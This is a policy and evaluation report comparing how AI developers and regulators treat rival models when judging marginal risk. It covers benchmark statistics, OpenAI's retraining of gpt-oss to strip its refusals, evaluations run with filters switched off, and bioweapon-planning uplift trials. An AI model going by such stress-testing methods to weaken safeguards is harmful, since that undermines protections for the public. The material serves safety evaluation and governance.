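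The larger gap is that Anthropic has to make the disclosures only when it judges the industry-wide risk to be high. If it rated the risk as moderate and proceeded partly because of a rival's model, it would not have to publish the comparison.

Outsiders may also see only part of the case, because Anthropic can redact trade secrets and dangerous details, though it must disclose that it has done so. Anthropic must get an outside review only if the report covers a model that has crossed the company's threshold for automating AI research and if the redactions prevent readers from judging the conclusions. Relying on marginal risk does not trigger a review, but the trust can request one.

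### Where the 2023 baseline matters

In May 2026, Anthropic rewrote its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons and added the 2023 baseline. The earlier version, reproduced in Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026), applied to models that could significantly help groups such as expert-backed teams make weapons far more damaging than COVID-19, but it did not specify a baseline.

Under the new wording, the test is whether a well-resourced team, perhaps with millions of dollars and support from recent PhDs, could use the model in place of a world-leading specialist. There might be only a few hundred such specialists. The blogger Zvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, called this a reasonable main scenario but worried that it left out other ways a model could help.

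Suppose a rival publishes an open-weight model that can replace the specialist, and Anthropic then builds a model with the same ability. Anthropic's model provides no uplift over a moving baseline, so it stays below the threshold, but it crosses the threshold when measured against the 2023 baseline. Under the 2023 baseline, Anthropic has to extend its existing protections to more kinds of requests, identify the most worrying ways to make such weapons, and share them with policymakers. The rival's model can still affect the later decision about whether to proceed, but Anthropic must recognize that its own model is dangerous.

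This protection is limited because the policy gives 2023 only as an example of a baseline, and the threshold for known chemical and biological weapons has no date.

A historical baseline can also understate what AI has contributed. One test in Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research is whether AI progress has doubled from its earlier rate, or is expected to, probably because of automation. If progress would have slowed to half its old rate without AI tools, and the tools kept it at that old rate, they would have doubled the pace without crossing the threshold. Anthropic confirmed this reading in July 2026, saying the threshold is meant to detect the start of dramatic self-improvement. A steady rate gives less reason to expect that.

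### Commitments that depend on competitors

Anthropic has also made three commitments that apply only when its competitors are in a particular position. The first two concern "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross the threshold for automated AI research.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | To delay development and release until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
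| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument | To match or exceed those competitors' overall protection, delaying if necessary |
| It has strong evidence that a competitor has adopted a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt for similar or less effort or cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

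The second and third commitments use a careful competitor as the benchmark, as European transport regulators use the state of the art. They fit what Amodei calls a "Race to the Top", in which one company's good practices pressure others to copy them.

None of the three requires a delay when a close competitor has weak safeguards, which is when Anthropic would have most reason to argue that its own marginal risk is low. The policy says only that the company would strongly consider pausing in other circumstances. The standard of evidence also favours continuing development, because neither commitment to delay applies if Anthropic cannot tell how far ahead it is or how well its competitors protect their models. The 1985 export law similarly favoured exporters when the government had doubts but no reliable evidence.

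Anthropic can still act without being required to. A revision in April 2026 made explicit that the company could pause development whenever it thought appropriate (Anthropic, 2026). On 30 November, Amodei wrote that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). This is stronger evidence of restraint than endorsing a slowdown, because withholding a product means giving up sales. But the pause covers only release, and Amodei still considers a halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable.

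### Whether Anthropic's risk reports used the argument

Anthropic did not need the marginal-risk argument in its February 2026 report, the first under the new policy. It rated both its marginal and its absolute risk from known chemical and biological weapons as very low but not negligible, and every other priority risk as low or very low. Anthropic justified continuing by saying that these risks were low and that staying among the leading developers let it do useful work. It added that the second reason might matter more if the risks rose.

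That report uses "absolute" risk in an unusual sense, to mean the risk there would be if every developer had models and practices like Anthropic's. Suppose ten such companies would together create a 1% yearly risk of disaster, but weaker safeguards at the other nine raise the real figure to 5%. The report's absolute risk would be 1%. This is a good test of whether Anthropic's conduct would be tolerable if everyone copied it, and it prevents the company from excusing itself by pointing to worse competitors, but it doesn't measure the danger people actually face.

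The February report also stated that widely known methods could get round the refusals of most AI models that lacked filters like Anthropic's. Anthropic used this as a reason to keep its filters, since its own models would have been just as easy to misuse without them. The same fact could have supported a marginal-risk argument, because attackers could have found help elsewhere.

Several ratings were worse in Anthropic's next report, published on 14 August. Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned AI in high-stakes settings from very low to low, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The August *Risk Report* (2026) still argued that the expected harm from known misalignment was low. Anthropic also rated biological risk as low but not negligible, according to Zvi, who noted that the report covered both marginal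 and absolute risk. Because these ratings were so low, Anthropic appears not to have needed the argument in August either. The trust had not requested an outside review.

The August report also showed how hard it is to judge safeguards. For 11 months, Anthropic's biological-weapons filters did not run on conversations with contractors who were giving feedback on its models. Zvi explained that about 50,000 people had 133 million exchanges with the models, and that the filters were off because the traffic was labeled for internal use. A company that can overlook a gap this large in its own protections should be cautious about claiming to know how well a competitor's safeguards work.

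### OpenAI's four conditions

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, in its April 2025 version, requires safeguards for models that reach a "High" or "Critical" level of capability in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. If another developer releases a model at one of those levels without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements in that area. It has to meet four conditions:

1. It has rigorously confirmed that the other developer has done this.
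2. It judges that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
3. It publicly acknowledges the change.
4. It keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to support that claim.

The first condition rules out relying on a model that a competitor is expected to release but has not yet released. The 1979 export law likewise required that buyers could actually get the item.

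The fourth condition is meant to prevent a race to the bottom, but it sets a low minimum. If OpenAI's safeguards stopped 99% of harmful attempts and a competitor's stopped 50%, OpenAI could weaken its own to 60% and still meet the condition. The second condition would have to prevent that, because attackers who don't know about the competitor's model would still benefit from OpenAI's weaker safeguards. The word "meaningfully" leaves room for several small reductions that each seem harmless, unless OpenAI considers their combined effect.

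OpenAI also uses a fixed baseline to decide whether a model is dangerous. A model reaches the High level in biology if it helps people with basic technical training create known threats meaningfully more than the tools available in 2021 did. As at Anthropic, a competitor's model does not change that classification, but it can affect which safeguards OpenAI requires.

OpenAI did not need the clause when it released its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025, because it had found that they did not reach the High level. An internal safety group advises on such decisions, and OpenAI's leadership makes them. The framework requires the company to acknowledge publicly any use of the clause.

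### Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon

Four other companies published frameworks in February 2025 that take different approaches. Companies revise these documents often, so the 2025 wording shows each company's reasoning at the time but may not be its current policy. Anthropic, for example, revised its policy four times in the five months after its February 2026 rewrite.

**Google DeepMind** recommended some of its protections for the whole industry, because they would do much less good if only one company adopted them. It said its own adoption might depend on whether other organisations adopted them too. This condition is broader than crediting a particular model, because Google DeepMind would not have to show that a competitor offered the same capability. Its framework also had no equivalent of OpenAI's four conditions.

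Meta's highest risk level applied to a model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario and whose risk Meta could not reduce. Meta would stop developing such a model. Read literally, "uniquely" limits this level to the first model that makes a scenario possible, so a second model that was just as dangerous would not reach it. Meta had a lower level for models that gave significant uplift without enabling a complete scenario, and it would not release those.

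Meta also considered only "net new" outcomes, which people could not already achieve at the same scale or cost with existing tools. Meta was a leading publisher of open-weight models at the time, so its earlier releases could have become part of the baseline for its later ones. Meta has since published a 2026 framework, so the 2025 test is mainly useful as an example of how much a test's wording can affect what counts as already available.

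Microsoft and Amazon both compare a model with what is already available, but at different stages. Microsoft treats the comparison as one part of a broader risk assessment, so its staff can still judge a model dangerous even if an open-weight model offers similar help. Amazon includes the comparison in its definition of a dangerous capability. A model crosses its threshold for chemical and biological weapons only if it provides material uplift beyond other publicly available research or tools. If "tools" includes other companies' models, a strong open-weight release could keep Amazon's next model below the threshold, and the safeguards linked to it would not apply.

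### The European code and California's law

According to GovAI, company frameworks have influenced legislation, including the EU AI Act and California's SB 53. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the Act. Most leading American developers signed it, but Meta refused.

The code credits availability most clearly in its rules on model theft. Developers normally have to protect their most advanced models with strong cybersecurity, but a model is exempt if it is less capable than at least one model whose weights anyone can download. The US AI Diffusion rule uses the same reasoning, though the code does not include that rule's method for comparing models. The exemption has the same weakness as the rule if developers compare only general ability, because a model that is weaker overall may still be worth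 stealing for one dangerous skill.

The exemption covers only security. A developer still has to assess and reduce the other risks from its model.

The code also reduces some duties for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. For example, the developer does not have to bring in independent outside evaluators. The reference model must either have been on the market before the code was published or have gone through the code's full risk assessment with an acceptable result. The developer must also know enough about the reference model's design and safeguards to make the comparison, which will usually be easiest with one of its own models, and must have no reasonable grounds to think the reference model's risks are unacceptable. A competitor's model therefore does not qualify just because it has been released, and a badly protected one would be a poor candidate.

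The new model must score no higher than the reference on suitable tests, apart from negligible differences, and must not create materially different risks. The requirement for a full assessment also makes gradual drift harder, because a developer cannot use a lightly assessed new model as the reference for the next one. However, the exception for models released before the code means that some reference models never had to pass its assessment.

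California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large AI developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and to report on their new models. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes risks from information that is publicly accessible in a substantially similar form "from a source other than a foundation model". A developer can therefore discount a recipe in a textbook, but not one available only from a competitor's chatbot.

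This exclusion gives the law a nearly fixed baseline without setting a date. It also avoids the problem of small increases, because developers cannot justify a new AI model by pointing to what earlier ones already provide. The exclusion covers only information, so it would not help a developer whose model carried out a cyberattack by itself. But SB 53 does not set a maximum level of risk, so a developer can still release a model because its competitors offer the same capability, provided that it follows its published framework and does not mislead the public about the danger.

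### How the policies compare with the export-control test

None of these policies is based on Part 768, the US regulation on foreign availability, so the comparison below is this report's analysis, not the companies' or legislators' view of their own rules. The comparison replaces Part 768's requirement for a non-US source with "independent source", because a developer's equivalent concern is whether the other model depends on the developer's own work.

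| Policy | Available in fact | Independent source | Sufficient quantity | Comparable quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2026 | Partly: reports what it knows about competitors | Not required | Not required | Compares capabilities and safeguards |
| OpenAI, 2025 | Yes: must confirm the other release | Not required | Partly: overall risk must not meaningfully rise | Same capability level, with weaker safeguards |
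| Google DeepMind, 2025 | Not required | Not required | Not required | Considers whether others adopt similar protections |
| Meta, 2025 | Existing tools | Not required | Partly: considers scale and cost | Whether the model "uniquely" enables the harm |
| Microsoft, 2025 | Currently available tools, including open-weight models | Not required | Not required | Uplift beyond those tools |
| Amazon, 2025 | Publicly available research or tools | Not required | Not required | Material uplift beyond them |
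| EU code, security exemption | Yes: weights must be downloadable | Not required | Met in effect, since anyone can copy the weights | The downloadable model must be more capable |
| SB 53 | Yes: information must be public | Must not be an AI foundation model | Not required | Substantially similar information |

The policies also differ in who makes the decision and how long it lasts.

| Policy | Who decides | What must be disclosed | Whether the finding expires |
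|---|---|---|---|
| Part 768 | The Commerce Secretary, unless the President overrides | The determination | No fixed date, but officials can review it |
| Anthropic, 2026 | Two executives, plus the board and trust if the argument plays a major role | Four disclosures, if the absolute risk is high | No, but a new report is due every three to six months |
| OpenAI, 2025 | Company leadership | The change, and support for the claim of better protection | No fixed date |
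| Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, 2025 | The company | Nothing specific to the comparison | No fixed date |
| EU code | The developer, overseen by the EU's AI Office | Assessments go mainly to the AI Office | If a reference model loses its status, the developer has six months to replace it or meet the full duties |
| SB 53 | The developer, with enforcement by the state attorney general | The risk framework and reports on new models | No fixed date |

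Most company policies leave out the criterion of quantity, which in export control meant whether foreign suppliers could meet a country's needs. For AI misuse, the equivalent is whether the people who might cause harm know about the model that is already available and can run it. OpenAI's condition on overall risk comes closest to requiring the company to assess this, but OpenAI does not say how it would do so.

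No company policy includes a check on whether a competing model is independent of the company's own work. Anthropic acknowledges in its February report that other developers may train models on Claude's outputs in breach of its terms (distillation), learn from its methods, or invest more because of its commercial success. A company could therefore help to create a dangerous rival model and later cite that model as a reason to relax its own safeguards. Part 768, by contrast, calls for information from exporters on how far a foreign product depends on American parts.

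Anthropic's regular reports are the closest thing to an expiry date, because the company must reassess its competitors' models if it wants to use the argument again. Between reports, it must publish an extra analysis if it releases a significantly more capable model, but not if a competitor strengthens its safeguards or withdraws the closed model the comparison depended on.

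## Tests that compare a new model with available ones

A developer that wants to cite a rival's model needs evidence of what that model can do. The most direct method is to run the same dangerous-capability tests on the new model and the best available models, and treat the difference in scores as the capability the new model adds. If the new model solves 60% of a set of hacking exercises and the best downloadable model solves 55%, the new model adds five percentage points on that test. The difference is only a proxy for uplift, because nobody knows exactly how a higher score changes the chance of a successful attack. Tse and colleagues note that most evaluations of open-weight models still do not make such comparisons systematically.

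The comparison is fair only if testers put the same effort into drawing out each model's full ability, which is called equal elicitation. A low score can mean that a model lacks the ability, that it refused to answer, or that the testers gave it poor tools. SecureBio, a non-profit that assesses biological risks, compared a pre-release model with two others that refused between 35% and 90% of the questions on some biology tests. For example, a model that refuses 60% of the questions and answers 80% of the rest correctly would have a raw score of 32%, lower than that of a model that answers every question and gets half right. SecureBio therefore corrected the scores for refusals. The correction is imperfect because a model might have done worse on the questions it refused than on those it answered.

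### OpenAI's study of gpt-oss

The leading example of this kind of test comes from OpenAI, which released the open-weight models gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) studied how dangerous gpt-oss-120b could become if someone retrained it to cause harm.

Developers of earlier open models often estimated the danger by reporting how often the model refused unsafe requests, although users can train those refusals away. On a set of long questions about the stages of making a biological weapon, the published gpt-oss scored zero because it refused to answer. After retraining, it scored above the expert baseline of about 20%, an ability that tests of the published version alone would have missed.

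The researchers imagined an attacker with strong technical skills and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, who could retrain gpt-oss but could not build a similar model from scratch. They trained the model to comply with harmful requests, then trained one version further in biology and web browsing and another in cybersecurity. OpenAI did not release either version.

OpenAI compared these versions with three open-weight models from Chinese developers (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and with its own closed model, o3. For biology, it used a version of o3 that did not refuse, to set an upper limit on what an attacker could get by tricking the public version.

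| Biology test | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against o3 | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against the open models |
|---|---|---|
| Finding errors in published laboratory protocols | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek |
| Tacit knowledge (what specialists know but rarely write down) | About one point better | Similar to Kimi K2 |
| Long questions on making biological weapons | Worse | No clear difference from any of the three |
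| Troubleshooting unpublished protocols | Worse | Clearly better than the others |
| Four outside tests run with SecureBio | Similar on average | About 3–5 points better than DeepSeek, the only one tested |

On both protocol tests, the fine-tuned model still scored below the expert baseline. The cybersecurity version scored three points below o3 on professional-level capture-the-flag exercises, in which contestants break into software to find a hidden piece of text. The extra training had improved its score by less than the margin of error. Its failures were mostly due to general problems, such as managing time badly, misusing tools and abandoning promising approaches. Without hints, no model completed any of five simulated attacks on computer networks.

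### How the comparison supported release

OpenAI used these results to answer two questions in its model card, the technical report published with gpt-oss. The first was whether an attacker could raise gpt-oss to the High level of danger in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. OpenAI had already judged that o3 was below that level, and the retrained gpt-oss was mostly weaker than o3, so it was probably below that level too. OpenAI's internal safety group agreed. The second question was whether gpt-oss would significantly advance the biological capabilities of open models. OpenAI concluded that this was unlikely, because on most tests another open model already scored about as well.

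The first answer depends on how far o3 was below the High level. OpenAI judged it well below that level in cybersecurity. In biology it was close, according to METR (2025), an independent evaluator that reviewed the method before release. o3 had passed the expert baseline on three of four biology tests, so the fourth, on published protocols, mattered a great deal. METR asked for clear criteria for the High level, but OpenAI said only that it had set thresholds internally in advance, so outsiders cannot tell how much room for error there was.

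METR made 17 recommendations, and OpenAI indicated it had adopted nine. The review covered the testing method but not whether OpenAI should publish the weights. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and had to send its account to OpenAI for approval, though it said this did not change its conclusions.

The most obvious flaw in the comparison behind the second answer worked against OpenAI. The researchers did not retrain the other open models for harm, and mostly tested them without web browsing. That probably understated what attackers could get from those models and so exaggerated what gpt-oss added, which makes the finding of little added capability more convincing. However, the researchers may also have failed to draw out gpt-oss's full ability, since their training data were limited and their tools fairly simple.

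The models used for comparison also changed during the study. OpenAI began with DeepSeek R1-0528, and SecureBio found that the retrained gpt-oss generally did better. Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking then came out, and OpenAI found in its own tests that they were competitive with the retrained model. The retrained model would have looked like a slightly larger advance a few weeks earlier, although its lead over DeepSeek was already small.

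Wallace and colleagues concluded that the marginal risk was small but warned that the results were noisy. They recommended that developers also consider absolute risk, because small advances can add up over successive releases.

### Later open models

The gpt-oss results were soon out of date. In the autumn of 2025 CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested the new open model Kimi K2 Thinking and found it the most capable Chinese model yet. Closed models also improved quickly. TechInformed reported that scores on OpenAI's capture-the-flag exercises rose from 27% for GPT-5 to 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max within a few months. In December 2025 OpenAI warned that its coming models would probably reach the High level in cybersecurity (Axios, *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says*, 2025).

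By the summer of 2026, gpt-oss was no longer a suitable baseline for a strong new model. In its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI judged that GLM-5.2, released in June, was probably the most capable open-weight model at the time. Its cyber capabilities were similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model that Anthropic had released four months earlier.

A month later, Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 as a service and planned to publish the weights. *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (UK AISI and CAISI, 2026) compared it with GLM-5.2 and the leading American closed models. One test, ExploitBench, measures how far a model can get in turning known flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser into working attacks. Another, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours.

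| | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Most cyber-capable models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | Significantly higher |
| Most severe outcome, running any code on the target | Not given here | 0 of 41 tasks | 20 of 41 tasks on average |
| Average step reached in The Last Ones | 11 of 32 | 17 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |

Kimi K3 was therefore far behind the best closed models but clearly ahead of the best open one. It also completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts. The institutes had previously seen four publicly released closed models complete it, the best in six or seven of ten attempts.

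The American models' scores probably overstate what the public could get from them, because the institutes switched off the models' outer safeguards, such as filters, to measure their full ability. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. GLM-5.2 was therefore the relevant comparison for someone whom the closed models' safeguards would block. The gpt-oss study has the same limitation, because its biology tests used a version of o3 without refusals.

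### Tests that are too easy or too hard

When most models get nearly everything right, a test is saturated and can make unequal models look equal. CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 show how much this matters:

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| School competition mathematics (OTIS AIME) | 98.6% | 97.1% | 99.5% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 91.4% | 90.9% | 92.9% |
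| Difficult capture-the-flag exercises | 39.3% | 48.4% | 65.6% |
| Building exploits (ExploitBench) | 21.4% | 38.1% | 57.2% |

On the first two tests, the open model appears to match or slightly beat Opus 4.8. On ExploitBench, Opus 4.8 scores almost 17 points higher than the open model, and Mythos Preview scores almost 36 points higher. A developer that compared only the saturated tests could sincerely conclude that an equivalent model was already available.

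The statistical method that CAISI uses to combine tests helps explain why. It comes from research on school examinations and estimates an ability for each model and a difficulty for each question:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

CAISI plots ability on a scale where 400 extra points multiply the odds of success by ten. The same advantage in ability raises the chance of success by different amounts, depending on how hard the question is. If a model has a 10% chance of solving a hard question, its odds are 1 to 9. A model 400 points stronger has odds of 10 to 9, or a 53% chance, a gain of 43 percentage points. On an easy question that the weaker model solves 90% of the time, the stronger model's chance is 99%, a gain of nine percentage points.

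Very hard tests also hide differences between models. Without hints, every model scored zero on OpenAI's simulated network attacks, which showed that none could yet do them but not which was closest. Testers need questions that the models get right only some of the time, and they have to replace those questions as models improve. OpenAI, for example, stopped reporting its high-school-level cyber exercises.

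Another weakness of public tests is that a developer may have trained its model on the questions. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 on coding. But CAISI found GLM-5.2 significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on an unpublished test in which a model rewrites software in another programming language. Leaked questions may explain some of the disagreement, but the tests also measured different skills.

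### Unequal tools and computing budgets

Small changes in a test's set-up can affect scores more than the difference between models does. CAISI ran its mathematics tests with a prompt that Z.ai recommended, and found that scores were 5–10% lower without it. The leading models were a few points apart on those tests, so a poorly chosen prompt could have reversed their order.

CAISI ran the models through the same agent software on most tasks and gave them equal budgets, measured in tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes) or messages. It ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers with the settings Z.ai recommended, and checked that it could reproduce some of Z.ai's published scores. Such a check is especially valuable for the already available model in a comparison, because setting that model up badly leads testers to overestimate what the new one adds.

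The number of attempts also affects the comparison. Suppose model A solves an exercise in 20% of attempts and model B in 10%. If each has 12 independent attempts and one success is enough, A succeeds 93% of the time and B 72%. If B has 12 attempts and A only one, B appears much better, because it succeeds 72% of the time and A only 20%. OpenAI counted an exercise as solved if any of 12 attempts succeeded, so its scores apply to an attacker who can keep trying.

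Even equal budgets may not match what an attacker would spend. Someone with $1,000 could run a cheap open model many more times than an expensive closed one. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per exercise to solve 75% of the professional set. Hundreds of attempts may be practical for someone searching public code for flaws, but not for an intruder trying to avoid detection on a live network. Testers can report scores at several budgets to show whether a comparison holds for both kinds of attacker.

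### When the difference is small

Suppose that a new model answers 62 of 100 questions correctly and the best available model answers 58. The measured difference is four points. Each score has a standard error of about five points, because a different set of 100 questions would have given a somewhat different result. The standard error of the difference is:

√(0.62 × 0.38 ÷ 100 + 0.58 × 0.42 ÷ 100) ≈ 0.07, or 7 points

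The 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors on either side of the estimate, from roughly −10 to +18 points. The new model could be somewhat worse than the old one or much better.

A developer could accurately report that a small, noisy test found no statistically significant difference, even if the test could not rule out a ten-point gain that the developer had decided would be dangerous. Such tests make it harder to prove a claim in most research, but they make it easier here because the developer wants to find no difference. A better practice is to set the largest acceptable gain in advance and require the whole confidence interval for the gain to fall below it.

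With scores like these, each model would have to answer about 1,150 questions for testers to distinguish a four-point difference from zero. OpenAI's two protocol tests had 108 and 52 questions. Testers can reduce the error by comparing the models' answers to each question, since both models get the same questions, and by repeating each question. Repetition reduces the error from randomness in a model's answers but does not make the questions more representative.

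Wallace and colleagues tested a near-final version of the retrained gpt-oss model and scored it about one point above o3 on tacit knowledge. The model card used the version OpenAI released and placed o3 first. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) gives o3's lead as 1.2 points. The scores are too close for either ranking to mean much.

Published margins of error can also leave out differences in how a test was set up. CAISI's first report gave GLM-5.2 a score of 21.4% on ExploitBench, with a standard error of 0.9 points, but the later joint assessment gave it 24%. The change might be due to chance or to a difference in how the institutes ran the test. This uncertainty matters less when comparing GLM-5.2 with Kimi K3, because Kimi K3 leads by eight points.

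Results of zero need similar care. Kimi K3 failed to run its own code on the target in all 41 ExploitBench tasks, but a model that succeeded 7% of the time would still fail all 41 in about one of every 20 runs of the benchmark. Although 7% is a low success rate for a single attack, it would be worrying if a group could attempt thousands.

### What the scores leave out

These tests show how well particular models performed on particular tasks on a given date. Tests of short tasks can hide large differences in how reliably models complete long operations. If an attack has 32 steps, a model that completes each step 98% of the time finishes the attack 52% of the time, while a model that completes each step 95% of the time finishes only 19% of the time. This calculation assumes that any failed step ends the attack, though real agents can sometimes recover from mistakes.

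The UK's AI Security Institute found that open models were further behind closed ones on long simulated attacks than on narrow cyber tasks, according to Clark (2026) in *Import AI 465*. In *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, the security company Irregular found that GLM-5.2 often completed the early stages of an attack but solved none of the challenges in one set. Kimi K3 was much better at keeping track of a long attack and recovering from setbacks, but it produced no verified solutions on Irregular's harder set.

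Test scores are also a poor measure of how easy a model is to use. In RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, researchers gave Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, simple prompts with no meaningful cyber knowledge. It solved each of their capture-the-flag exercises in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. Some of these exercises had been too hard for novices and even fairly skilled users working with chatbots in 2025. Software that lets a model use tools and work through a task by itself can therefore give novices a capability that previously required expertise. A comparison in which experts operate both models would not measure that change.

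Wallace and colleagues acknowledged that models with equal scores might differ in how easy they are to run or retrain and how often they make things up. On one test of facts about people, gpt-oss gave false answers 49% of the time, compared with 36% for OpenAI's closed o4-mini. A novice in a laboratory could waste weeks on mistakes that an expert might notice.

Simulated attacks are also easier than real ones in some respects. The Last Ones has no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and its designers built in a route to the target. The RAND researchers point out that tests that measure only attack leave out how AI helps defenders. Tests of one model at a time also miss the gains that Jones and colleagues found from combining models.

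Tse and colleagues add that a comparison on release day cannot determine how much harm an open model will eventually cause, because users can keep modifying it. They recommend that developers define in advance which changes would require a new comparison.

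## Human trials and risk models

A human uplift trial measures how much a model helps people with a task. Comparing two models' scores shows what each model can do, but a person using a model may do better or worse than its score suggests. In a trial, researchers randomly assign participants to attempt the task with or without the model, and the difference between the groups' results is the uplift. If participants could choose, those who picked AI might also be more skilled or motivated, and researchers could mistake that advantage for the model's help.

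### The control group sets the baseline

Participants who work without the new model are the control group, and the tools they can use are the baseline. In a hypothetical trial, 10% of people succeed with internet search alone, 25% with the best open-weight model and 30% with a new model. The new model's uplift is 20 percentage points over the internet-only group but 5 points over the open-weight group. A developer that wants its risk assessment to account for what is already available needs the 5-point figure, because that baseline includes the open-weight model.

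Marginal uplift over open-weight models is much harder to measure than total uplift. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between success rates of 10% and 30%, researchers need about 60 people in each group. For a difference between 25% and 30%, they need about 1,250. A small trial with an open-weight control group will therefore usually find no statistically significant difference, even if a real one exists.

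Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed 16 people with experience running such trials and found that control groups vary widely. Some have only internet search or other non-AI tools, while others can consult human experts.

A few trials do use an available model as the control. Reflection AI ran one before it released its open-weight model Beam (*Beam Model Technical Report*, 2026). Twenty participants without a scientific education had five hours to write a plan for recreating a dangerous virus. Ten could use only Beam, and the other ten only Kimi K3, an open-weight model that was already available. An expert scored the plans, and the Kimi K3 group averaged 6.6 points against 0.4 for the Beam group.

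A single Kimi K3 user, who scored 56, produced most of that difference. Without that person, the group's average would have been about 1.1. Seventeen of the 20 participants scored zero, so the task was too hard to separate the two models.

Beam's refusals may also have lowered its users' scores. In a separate test, Beam refused about 65% of high-risk biology requests and Kimi K3 refused no more than 36%. If refusals explain part of the gap, that part could disappear once somebody retrains Beam to comply.

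Reflection AI concluded that neither model gave novices material uplift. The scores suggest that most novices would not get far with either model in five hours. But the trial had no third group with internet search alone, so it could not measure the uplift from Kimi K3. It better supports the narrower claim that Beam did not help these novices more than Kimi K3 did, though even that is uncertain with ten people in each group.

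### Trials of attack planning

Two trials from 2024 found no statistically significant uplift, according to *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026). (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.) RAND assigned 15 teams to plan a biological attack using either the internet alone or the internet and a language model, and found no significant difference in the viability of their plans. OpenAI gave 50 experts and 50 students internet access, with or without GPT-4, and found at most mild uplift, which was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

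These results are now mainly of historical interest. RAND tested models from the summer of 2023, and its 15 teams were too few to detect anything but a very large effect.

Anthropic's 2025 trial of Claude Opus 4 was also small, with eight to ten people in each group, but it found that the model multiplied participants' scores by about 2.5. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that this result contributed to Anthropic's decision to release the model with stronger safeguards. The trial was too small to establish the size of the effect, but it could still add to Anthropic's doubts that the risk was low.

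Amazon ran a much larger trial on an unreleased model. Gupta and colleagues recruited 527 people, most of whom had taken a relevant college course but had no degree in the subject, to plan chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. They worked in three groups:

- One group planned for a day with internet search but no AI model.
- Another planned for a day with the model.
- The third planned without the model on the first day, then revised the plan with it on the second.

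Experts scored the plans without knowing which ones the model had helped with. Amazon counted uplift as material only if it was statistically significant and at least 10% of the scoring scale, for both new and revised plans. The model's uplift met these criteria only for radiological attacks. Amazon then trained the model not to give the kinds of help it had given and updated its content filters. When the researchers repeated the test, the uplift no longer met the criteria.

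Experts also rated the model's instructions as expert-level in 19% to 69% of the plans, depending on the type of weapon. Yet only one type showed material uplift, so expert-level instructions alone do not show that a model adds much to what people can find online.

Nobody revised a plan without the model, so some of the improvement on the second day may have come from the four extra hours of work. A comparison group that spent those hours revising with internet search would have separated the model's effect from the effect of the extra time.

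Amazon's choice of control group also helps to clarify what its safety policy means by publicly available "tools". In this trial, they did not include other companies' models, so any help that people could already get from a rival's chatbot counted as uplift from Amazon's model. This made the test stricter than one that gave the control group an open-weight model.

### The largest laboratory trial

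By early 2025 OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, but it was unclear whether a novice could use such a model to do laboratory work they could not otherwise do. METR (2026) gives this uncertainty as the reason for a trial that the non-profit Active Site ran in summer 2025.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which 153 people with little laboratory experience had eight weeks to complete five tasks that represent the skills needed to produce a virus. Nobody taught them the techniques. One group could use the internet, but AI tools were blocked on their devices and on the network. The other group could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the filters for dangerous requests switched off.

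Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 with internet access but no AI (6.6%). This difference could easily be due to chance. The researchers had expected success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, and had chosen the number of participants accordingly. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a near doubling of the success rate, from 6.6% to 12%.

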